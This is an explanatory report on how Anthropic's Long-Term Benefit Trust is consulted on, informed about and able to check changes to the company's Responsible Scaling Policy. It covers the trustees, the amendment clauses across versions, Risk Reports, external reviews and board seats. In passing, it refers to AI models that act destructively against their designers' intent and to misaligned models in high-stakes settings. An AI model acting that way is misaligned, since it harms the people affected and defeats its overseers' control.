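# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy

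## What are the Trust and the scaling policy, and how are they connected?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (the scaling policy), the company sets out how it will assess its models for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it will apply. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, who elect a majority of its board of directors. The board can change the scaling policy after consulting the Trust. How far the trustees can restrain such changes depends on their rights, which modify ordinary company law.

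### The company and its directors

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. In such a company, stockholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and oversees the chief executive, whose team runs the business. Stockholders can also remove directors or sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of care and loyalty. Many companies pay their directors partly in stock, so that directors gain when stockholders do. In its 2023 announcement of the Trust, Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Scholars disagree about whether directors may favour customers or the general public over stockholders. Anthropic left that debate aside because, whichever side is right, all the main ways of holding directors accountable push them towards the stockholders' financial interests.

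A public benefit corporation departs from this default in one respect. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and against a public purpose stated in its charter, the founding document that also sets its share classes and their votes. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes this balancing as a requirement, whereas in 2023 it described directors as having legal latitude. The two descriptions are compatible because directors must weigh all three interests but have considerable freedom in how much weight to give each.

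The public benefit form does not change who can hire and fire the directors. A board that neglected the public would still answer only to stockholders, who might not mind. Anthropic gave this as its reason for going further. It said the form permits directors to consider outsiders but gives them no incentive to do so and makes them accountable to nobody outside the company.

### Why Anthropic created the Trust

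The company based its case on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Factory pollution is a standard example of a cost, and Anthropic also cited the systemic risk that banks create and the national security risk from weapons manufacturing. Education creates a benefit, since it helps many people besides the student. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over the terms of their contracts with a company, but the general public has no contract through which to charge for the harm it suffers or pay for the benefit it receives.

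Anthropic reasoned that the larger a company's externalities (its effects on outsiders), the less ordinary corporate governance serves those outsiders. It thought AI might have larger externalities than any earlier technology, including security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, but also enormous gains in health and safety. Laws and social norms restrain other hazardous industries to some extent, but Anthropic thought they had not yet caught up with AI.

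Anthropic saw little conflict between profit and public benefit in everyday commercial decisions, so it did not expect the Trust to intervene in them. The trustees were to focus on extreme events and long-range questions. Anthropic's example is close to the subject of the scaling policy. It said the Trust can ensure that the company's leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to give them nation-state-level security, rather than put being first to market above everything else.

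This is a good argument for making directors answer to somebody besides stockholders, but a weaker one for this particular body, because the public does not choose the trustees and cannot dismiss them. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wrote that it was not yet ready to offer the design as an example to others. It phased in the Trust's power over the board, partly so that it could correct mistakes along the way, and added failsafe provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

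### From committee to purpose trust

A forerunner of the Trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", appeared in the investment documents for Anthropic's Series A funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company meanwhile looked for candidates and improved the legal structure. Outside lawyers helped design the structure and then looked for weaknesses in it. When its Series C round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, a new class of shares that only the Trust would hold.

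The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees of an ordinary trust manage property for particular beneficiaries, while trustees of a purpose trust pursue a stated aim. Here the aim mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with a commitment to the people its conduct affects. Morley, Berger and Simmerman acted for Anthropic as lawyers, so they are well placed to describe the design but less so to judge its merits.

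A trust without beneficiaries needs someone else who can enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trustees, gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of its equity for long enough. They mention no such right for members of the public, whose lack of a contract was the reason for creating the Trust. The public therefore appears to have no legal claim on the trustees either, although the Trust Agreement might say more. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), observed that the agreement was not public as of 7 October 2026.

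Five voting trustees make the Trust's decisions. An administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, serves to keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law. The Trust holds Anthropic's Class T stock, which according to loops consists of a single share. The lawyers described a very small financial claim attached to this class, but Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the part of the registration statement addressed to investors, gives it no economic rights. The stock carries the right to elect and remove certain directors, called the Class T directors, but no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally.

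### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but they need not follow them. The trustees also elect most of the directors, so each group has some say in who joins the other.

Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers say short terms make the trustees re-evaluate one another often. The short terms do not force turnover, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served since the beginning. When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees hold no equity in the company, do not share in its profits, and are paid only for their time and service.

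Nine people have served on the Trust so far.

| Trustee | Position on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 | Before June 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | Before June 2025 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive and president, Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
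| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution; former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
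| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard University | October 2026 | Still serving |

As of late October 2026, the Trust has four members and one vacancy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the same four members, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Shah was still chair after the company's filing of 26 October.

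The Trust has not had its full five members since the first founding member left. The departures of Matheny and Christiano reduced it to three. Fontaine's appointment brought it to four, but in January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar was joining and that Bahl and Robinson were leaving, which reduced it to three again. Bernanke's appointment in July brought it back to four for about a month. A smaller Trust is not necessarily less effective, but when it had three members, losing one or two more would have left only one or two people to exercise its powers.

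Cuéllar's departure also bears on the trustees' independence. A former justice of the California Supreme Court, he served for about seven months and then stepped down to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. He gave up his seat before taking the job, and nothing in the published rules suggests he should not have taken it. But the bar on a financial stake evidently covers trustees only while they serve. A trustee who might later want a job at the company has some reason to stay on good terms with its management, and annual terms and a ban on equity do little to reduce that incentive.

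The trustees' expertise has also changed. Anthropic describes them in its prospectus as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center works on making AI systems behave as their designers intend, was the clearest example of expertise in AI safety. None of the four current trustees made a career in that field. Shah comes from global health, Fontaine from national security, Bernanke from economics and Stubbs from astrophysics. Stubbs is probably the closest to the technical questions. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and Kahn reports that Stubbs has written about keeping AI-assisted research reproducible when models give different answers to the same question. To judge a technical revision of the scaling policy, such as a change to the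 point at which a dangerous capability requires stronger safeguards, the trustees would probably have to rely on other people's assessments, possibly those of Anthropic's own staff.

### The scaling policy and the link to the Trust

The scaling policy is a document that Anthropic writes for itself. The company published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. The policy covers catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, either because people misuse it (to make a biological weapon, say) or because it acts destructively on its own, contrary to its designers' intent. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter safety and security measures at each higher level. Anthropic committed to testing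 a model every time its "effective compute", roughly the computing power behind it, had grown fourfold. It set the tests to trigger somewhat below the capabilities that worried it, so that a model could not reach those capabilities between tests. If the company's ability to build stronger models outran its ability to apply the matching safeguards, it would pause the scaling, delay the deployment of new models, or both. At the third level, it committed not to deploy a model that showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse when expert testers attacked it. It had not yet written the measures for the fourth level, and promised to do so before reaching the third. Anthropic compared this approach to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product, but it can rewrite its own policy, while a car maker cannot rewrite the safety standards set by law.

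The board approves changes to the scaling policy, and the Trust elects some of its directors. These Class T directors hold four of the board's seven seats when none is vacant. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees have no vote on the policy, but they can give the board their view of a proposed change, elect directors they expect to judge such changes well, and remove a Class T director who they think has judged badly. Anthropic describes the majority elected by the Trust as accountable to the stockholders as well as to the Trust.

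## Who may change the scaling policy, and does the Trust approve or only advise?

The board decides whether to change the scaling policy, and the Trust only advises. None of the nine versions Anthropic published between September 2023 and July 2026 gave the trustees a veto over amendments. The versions differ in who may propose an amendment and how early the public hears of it.

### The amendment clause in each version

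In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) promised to follow an "Update Process" that included approval by the board "following consultation with" the Trust, and to write any update into the document before acting on it. It repeated the rule on board approval and Trust consultation when it announced the policy.

A year later, Anthropic reworded the clause. Under version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic kept that wording in version 2.1, and in the glossary of version 2.2 it described the Trust as an external body that it consults on policy changes.

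Anthropic rewrote almost the whole policy for version 3.0 but changed little in this clause except the deadline for publishing a new text. The clause stayed the same in version 3.1 and has the same wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It almost certainly read the same in versions 3.2 and 3.3, because the changelog lists no change to it in either.

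| Version and date | Who proposes | Who approves | The Trust's part | When the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Not specified | The board | Consultation, before the board approves | Before Anthropic implements the change |
| 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Consultation | Before the change takes effect |
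| 3.0 (February 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (April 2026), 3.3 (May 2026), 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Consultation | On or before the day the change takes effect |

The change from "following consultation" to "in consultation" may matter a little. The 2023 wording had the trustees give their view before the board voted. The later wording would also fit a single meeting in which the directors heard the trustees and then voted. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 mentions new internal governance procedures but not this change, which may have been just a drafter's preference.

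The rule on who may propose amendments probably has more effect. Since version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have controlled which amendments reach the board. Under the policy, they also decide whether Anthropic has assessed a model's risks adequately and may go ahead with it. The trustees can suggest an amendment informally, and in January 2026 Anthropic described "advising the Board and leadership" as part of the Trust's role, but they cannot put one to a vote. Read literally, the clause does not let the directors start an amendment either, but they can tell the chief executive to propose one.

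Anthropic has promised to notify the public of changes to the policy but has never given it a say in them. Until version 3.0, the company had to publish a new version before it took effect, with no minimum notice period. Now it can publish on the day the version takes effect. Since version 2.0 it has also promised to record the differences between versions in a changelog. The entry for version 3.0, by far the largest revision, is one sentence calling it a comprehensive rewrite and a link to an explanation elsewhere. On its page of current and past versions, Anthropic (2026) offered a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would not have been much use, but anyone who wanted to know exactly what had been removed had to compare the two documents themselves.

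### Approval, consultation and notice

A hypothetical amendment shows why it matters whether the Trust approves changes or only advises on them. Anthropic currently commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose publishing the report only once a year, and the trustees object that models change too much in a year.

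If the change needed the Trust's approval, it would fail. The company could drop the idea, try to persuade the trustees or offer them a shorter interval, but until they agreed it would still have to publish a report at least every six months.

If the Trust had a right to be consulted, the company would have to show the trustees the proposal and the directors would have to hear their objection. The directors might be convinced and keep the six-month limit. They might also disagree and vote for annual reports, and the amendment would be as valid as if the trustees had supported it.

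If the Trust had only a right to notice, the company would have to tell the trustees about the change but could wait until the board had adopted it. The trustees could still complain, but the board would not have to hear them before voting.

Under the amendment clause, changes to the policy are "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT", so the Trust advises but does not approve. Reading the clause as requiring a joint decision is hard to defend, because the policy uses the word "approval" where it requires the Trust's consent. For example, if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely because rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway, both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

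The rule for choosing outside reviewers of Risk Reports is even better evidence, because Anthropic changed it. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, the company chose the reviewers in consultation with the board and the Trust. Since version 3.2, it has had to consult the board and obtain the Trust's approval. That change gave the Trust approval power over the choice of reviewers, but Anthropic left the amendment clause as it was.

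Consulting the Trust has some advantages over requiring its approval. Anthropic calls the policy a living document and issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. Trustees with other jobs and limited technical expertise might have delayed useful corrections if each one had needed their consent. They could also have blocked amendments that made the policy stricter. But frequent revision also makes consultation harder to do well, since the trustees have less time to study each draft.

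Consultation probably gives the Trust more influence than it would give an ordinary advisory panel, because directors whom the trustees can remove have a reason to take the trustees' objections seriously.

### Changes that might skip the board or the Trust

Anthropic has never exempted minor edits from the clause. Read literally, it requires the board to consult the Trust even about the corrections of typos and formatting in version 3.4. An exemption would avoid this, but it would let the company decide which edits were minor, and that is not always obvious. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that its new definition of one capability threshold involved some changes of substance. The threshold marks the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In version 3.4, it helps determine when the company must have an outside reviewer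 examine a heavily redacted Risk Report, so changing the definition can change when that review is required.

The clause has no emergency exemption either, although Anthropic has twice described circumstances in which it might loosen the policy. Version 1.0 described an "extreme emergency" in which, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make the case publicly as far as possible. It put this passage under the Update Process, so the board and the Trust would presumably still have had their usual roles. But it did not say so explicitly, and a real emergency might have left little time for either to act.

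In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the emergency passage with a much broader footnote. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls this an escape clause and concludes that it made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic attached the footnote to the sentence about board approval and consultation with the Trust. This most naturally means that lowering the safeguards would have been an amendment like any other, which the board could have adopted over the trustees' objections.

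Version 3.0 drops the escape clause, but the company no longer needs it. The company's most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, so it can fall short of them without amending the policy. The new version does give the Trust more power in one respect. If the company's case for going ahead rests heavily on what its rivals are doing, the trustees must approve the Risk Report, whereas under the old footnote the board would only have had to consult them.

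#### Interpretation

The Responsible Scaling Officer can also affect what the policy requires without amending it, because the officer's duties include making judgment calls about how to interpret and apply it. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic added that it would follow the judgment of the officer or the chief executive where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update. Until then, either of them could decide what an ambiguous passage meant without a board vote or input from the trustees.

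Something similar happened under version 1.0. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing whether a model can act autonomously. It conceded that, on one reading of an ambiguous passage, it should also have updated the policy. Anthropic thought the new tests were stronger and that the episode posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right. But it made the change without going through the Update Process, and on the stricter reading the board and the Trust should both have been involved.

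#### Rules that Anthropic moved out of the policy

Anthropic dealt with that ambiguity by putting less detail in the policy. Under version 1.0, if the company decided that a test was too cautious, it had to design a new one and update the policy through the Update Process before it could resume training. Version 2.0 stopped prescribing particular tests because, Anthropic explained, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That is a sensible reason, but the change also means that the company no longer has to consult the trustees when it replaces a test.

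The same has happened with some of the company's plans for reducing risk. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has kept many of them in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose public goals it does not treat as hard commitments. It shares the Roadmap with the board and the Trust, but the policy does not require it to get board approval for changes or consult the Trust about them. Anthropic promises only to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. In April 2026 it revised the Roadmap after achieving two of the goals, and replaced one of them, launching ambitious security research projects, with more detailed goals for those projects. That change looks harmless, but the company could weaken a goal the same way.

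The board and the Trust still have their roles in changes to the thresholds, which remain in the policy. Anthropic has revised at least one threshold in versions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4. The wording of the amendment clause has barely changed, but the clause now covers fewer of the details that determine how the company tests and protects its models.

### What the clause leaves open

Anthropic has not set a minimum period for consultation, so it could give the trustees a draft on the morning of the vote and still claim to have consulted them. It has not said whether they must see the final text, or whether a conversation with the chair would count as consulting the Trust. The board does not have to record the trustees' view, publish it or give reasons for rejecting it, so the public might never find out that they had opposed an amendment.

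These gaps stand out because Anthropic's rules for outside review of its Risk Reports are much more precise. When Anthropic commissions a full review, it must send the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. It asks for public comments within 30 days, and the reviewer may publicly criticise the company as long as it does not disclose confidential information. Anthropic could require a similar timetable and written opinion when it consults the trustees about an amendment.

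Anthropic has not specified any consequence for skipping the consultation. It calls the policy a voluntary framework, and the clause does not invalidate an amendment that the board adopts without hearing the trustees. An employee who knew about the omission could report it as a breach of the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes the amendments, may receive such reports, but staff can choose another recipient. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also pays for a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The company has not listed consulting the Trust among the commitments that the review must cover, though it seems an obvious thing to check.

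California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, as Williams and Freund point out, so amending only the scaling policy might not trigger that requirement.

### The board can amend the amendment clause

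The rule about amendments is part of the policy, so the board can change it like any other passage, by approving a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has already reworded the rule twice, in versions 2.0 and 3.0. The board would have to consult the Trust about a proposal to drop the consultation requirement, but could then remove it against the Trust's advice.

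The Trust has stronger rights under other parts of the policy. The trustees can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, and they can reject an outside reviewer. But they cannot stop the board from deleting the passages that give them those powers.

If the clause required the Trust's approval for every amendment, it would be much harder to remove, because the Trust would have to agree to its removal. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when changing it takes more than an ordinary majority, or someone else's agreement. Even an entrenched requirement would still be part of a voluntary policy, and the trustees might have no way to enforce it in court. The Trust's right to elect directors has firmer protection because it is in the charter, which the board cannot rewrite on its own.

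## What must the Trust be told, and what can it ask for?

The trustees can object to a change in the scaling policy only if they know about it and can judge what it would do. The charter and Delaware company law give them some information rights that the board cannot remove on its own, but these have little to do with model safety. Their rights to safety reports come from the scaling policy, which the board can rewrite after consulting them.

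| What the Trust receives or can ask for | Source of the right | When | Can the board remove it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of certain major company actions | Charter | Not given in Anthropic's announcement | No |
| Inspection of certain company records | Delaware law | On written demand, for a proper purpose | No |
| A statement on the company's public benefit | Delaware law | At least every two years | No |
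| Consultation on changes to the policy | Scaling policy | No minimum period | Yes |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Scaling policy | No deadline | Yes |
| Risk Reports, with staff feedback | Scaling policy | Promptly after the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve them | Yes |
| Briefings on training, tests and safeguards | Scaling policy | "Regularly" | Yes |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Scaling policy | On request | Yes |

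### Notice under the charter

When Anthropic created the Class T stock, it attached "protective provisions" to it. According to its 2023 announcement, these entitle the Trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Investors in private companies often have protective provisions too, but theirs usually let them block a merger or a sale of the company, whereas Anthropic's description of the Trust's provisions mentions only notice.

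The announcement doesn't list the actions that require notice or give a notice period, so it's unclear whether the trustees would hear of a merger weeks ahead or only after the board had agreed to it. The terms are in the charter. According to *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post on that document, the Class T terms take up about five pages of Article IV. The writer thought the protections looked like a real attempt to give the Trust some independence, but admitted to lacking the background to judge whether they were complete.

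A change to the scaling policy would probably not trigger notice, because few revisions of a voluntary policy could significantly alter the company. A very large change, such as abandoning the policy, might qualify. The charter's notice requirement would matter most if the board had already deleted the requirement to consult the Trust on amendments, because the charter would then be the trustees' only guarantee of hearing about the next amendment.

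### Rights as a stockholder

Anthropic has called the Trust "a different kind of stockholder", and any stockholder has some rights under Delaware law, including the right to inspect certain company records, such as the minutes of board meetings, if it has a proper purpose connected with its interest in the company. The Trust could probably use this right to find out how the directors had dealt with its objections to an amendment. But if the company refused, the trustees would have to go to court, which would take too long if they needed information about a model due for release the next week.

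Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its stated purpose. Anthropic plans to report every year. Its first annual report, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), ends with a commentary of about two pages from the Trust. The trustees presumably saw the company's self-assessment before writing their commentary. But a yearly report on subjects as broad as global stability and prosperity is a poor guide to whether a particular safeguard is strong enough.

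The unpublished Trust Agreement may give the trustees better rights to information than either the charter or the general law.

### Reports on the models

The second version of Anthropic's scaling policy introduced two kinds of report. Capability Reports set out the evidence on whether a model had reached one of the policy's capability thresholds, and Safeguards Reports assessed whether the company's protections were good enough for a model that had. The trustees received these reports after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had decided to release a model, and before the release itself. They could not veto the decision, but they could object to it.

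Since version 3.0, Anthropic has written Risk Reports instead. A Risk Report covers all the company's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's specialists draft the report and ask colleagues, and usually some outside experts, to criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and make the final decision about any plans to develop or deploy models. Once they have decided, they must "promptly" send the board and the Trust the report, their decision and the internal feedback.

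The internal feedback is useful because it can show the trustees where Anthropic's staff disagreed with the report. The policy does not include the outside experts' comments in the package, although the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see any that are available. The report must describe important changes in the safeguards since the previous report and any Roadmap goals the company missed.

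The trustees must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Such a report must also include an account of what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. The policy does not specify who decides whether a report relies on the comparisons heavily enough to need the Trust's approval. In practice this is probably up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least at first. The trustees have no veto in other situations, and learn of those decisions after the executives have made them. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, nonetheless counted the Trust among the "veto points" on big advances in capability.

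#### How long the trustees might wait

Anthropic does not tie its Risk Reports to model releases, and the reports can be up to six months apart. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model the day after that date, it could leave the model out of that report, and the next one might not appear until six months after publication. The trustees could therefore wait about seven months for a Risk Report that covers the model.

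The trustees would usually know something about it before then. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis. The trustees can read these public documents, but the policy does not require Anthropic to send them to the Trust in advance or with the internal feedback attached.

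Version 3.2 added a requirement to brief the trustees regularly on plans and developments related to the Risk Reports, including model training, tests of capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic described this as formalising the requirement, which suggests it was already giving briefings. These briefings may be the trustees' best source of information, because they can cover a model still in training. But "regularly" could mean every week or twice a year, and Anthropic chooses what to present.

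The delay also affects the trustees' advice on the policy. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August, and it amended the policy four times in between. Two of the amendments changed the threshold for models that can dramatically speed up AI research. To advise on those changes, a trustee would want to know how close Anthropic's latest models were to the threshold. By July the February report was more than four months old, so the trustees would have had to rely on briefings and on analyses of individual models.

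### Breaches of the policy

The scaling policy does not require Anthropic to tell the Trust when someone reports a breach. The company gives the board quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not it has confirmed them. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public. Anthropic revised its separate rules on reporting breaches in early 2026. In its summary of the changes, it mentioned more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informal questions, but did not indicate whether employees could now go to the trustees.

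The trustees may hear about a breach anyway. The directors they elect receive the quarterly updates, and The Standard reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, one of those directors, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality, and the policy does not specify how much they may tell the trustees. A Risk Report would also mention a breach that had caused a noteworthy departure from the safeguards described in the previous report, though perhaps months later.

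This omission is strange because the trustees elect most of the board and should know whether management is following the policy when they decide which directors to keep. Anthropic could fix it by sending the trustees the quarterly update it already prepares for the directors.

### Asking for an outside review

Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the trustees have been able to ask for an independent opinion on a Risk Report. Version 3.4 keeps this power and requires Anthropic to conduct a public or private external review of a report, or of sections of it, "upon the LTBT's request".

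Before this change, Anthropic had committed to an external review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and the public version left out important information. Williams and Freund criticised these conditions as too narrow and worried that Anthropic would be reviewing its own work. The conditions still determine when the company must commission a review without being asked. The trustees can trigger the redaction condition, because the Trust's judgement alone is enough for a report to count as significantly redacted. But the company decides whether a model is highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. The trustees can now ask for a review long before a model reaches that level.

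Anthropic selects the reviewer but needs the Trust's approval. The policy requires reviewers to know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead and to have reasons to be candid, which rules out a firm that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. Neither the organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic may remove from the reviewers' copy of the report only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, explain any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risks.

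The trustees can reject a proposed reviewer, but the policy does not let them nominate one. It is also unclear about who chooses between a public and a private review. If Anthropic insisted on a private one, the public might never know that the trustees had been worried enough to ask for a review. Anthropic does not promise to delay a release until the review is finished. It asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, by which time the model might already be on sale.

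The trustees do not appear to have announced any use of this power as of late October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the governance and review of Risk Reports, but it describes the new rules and does not show that the Trust has used them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticism of a Risk Report's methodology by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic can seek outside reviews itself, so METR's involvement does not show that the trustees asked for it. The policy does not require the company or the Trust to disclose a request, so the trustees may have made some privately.

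### Staff, budget and advisers

Anthropic mentions no staff, budget or advisers for the Trust in the 2023 announcement or the scaling policy. The Trust Agreement might allow the trustees to hire people at the company's expense, but Anthropic has not said so publicly, and there is no sign that the trustees have hired their own staff.

Without staff, the trustees would find it hard to check the company's work. The August Risk Report has more than 60 pages on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which is only one of the dangers it covers. It includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but a review by the company's own model is no substitute for independent advice.

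It would help the trustees a great deal to have two or three technical staff whom only they could hire and dismiss. These staff could question Anthropic's researchers, follow models through training and explain what a proposed amendment would change. The cost would be trivial for a company that expects a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

External reviewers are currently the closest thing to technical advisers that the scaling policy offers the Trust, but the trustees can call on them only about a Risk Report. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed raising a capability threshold, the policy would not entitle the trustees to an outside opinion before the board voted.

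## How many directors does the Trust choose?

The Trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own. It also nominates a fourth, but can appoint or remove that person only if a committee of the board agrees. The four are a majority of the board, but the Trust fully controls fewer than half the seats. The Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce that the Trust had done so until April 2026.

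### The phase-in

Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust would choose one of the five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any event.

Under the charter, as quoted by a commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust would get its third and last seat on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. The 2027 date fits the company's four-year promise, because Anthropic created the Class T stock in May 2023.

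The fundraising milestone came first. According to the post, the Trust was to get its second seat in July 2024 and its third in November 2024. Amazon invested another $2.75 billion in March 2024, eight months before the third seat was due, so that investment may well have taken Anthropic past the $6 billion mark. The Trust gained the right to a majority about two and a half years before the latest date the charter allowed.

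Other stockholders kept two seats. Holders of the voting common stock, typically founders and employees, elected one director. Certain holders of preferred stock, typically private investors, elected the other. Anthropic had created the second seat in 2023 so that investors would always have their own director.

### The directors the Trust appointed

The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023. It chose Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent, and Anthropic announced his appointment in May 2024. Anthropic emphasised his experience building technology companies and his knowledge of data infrastructure, which it expected to help it serve business customers. Luke Muehlhauser, an existing director, left at about the same time, so the board still had four members and an empty seat.

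A year later, the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder and chairman of Netflix. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said the trustees chose him for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for a research programme on AI and humanity.

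Chris Liddell joined the board on 13 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term. Anthropic did not say whether the Trust had elected him. In April, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, and Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust "now make up a majority of the Board".

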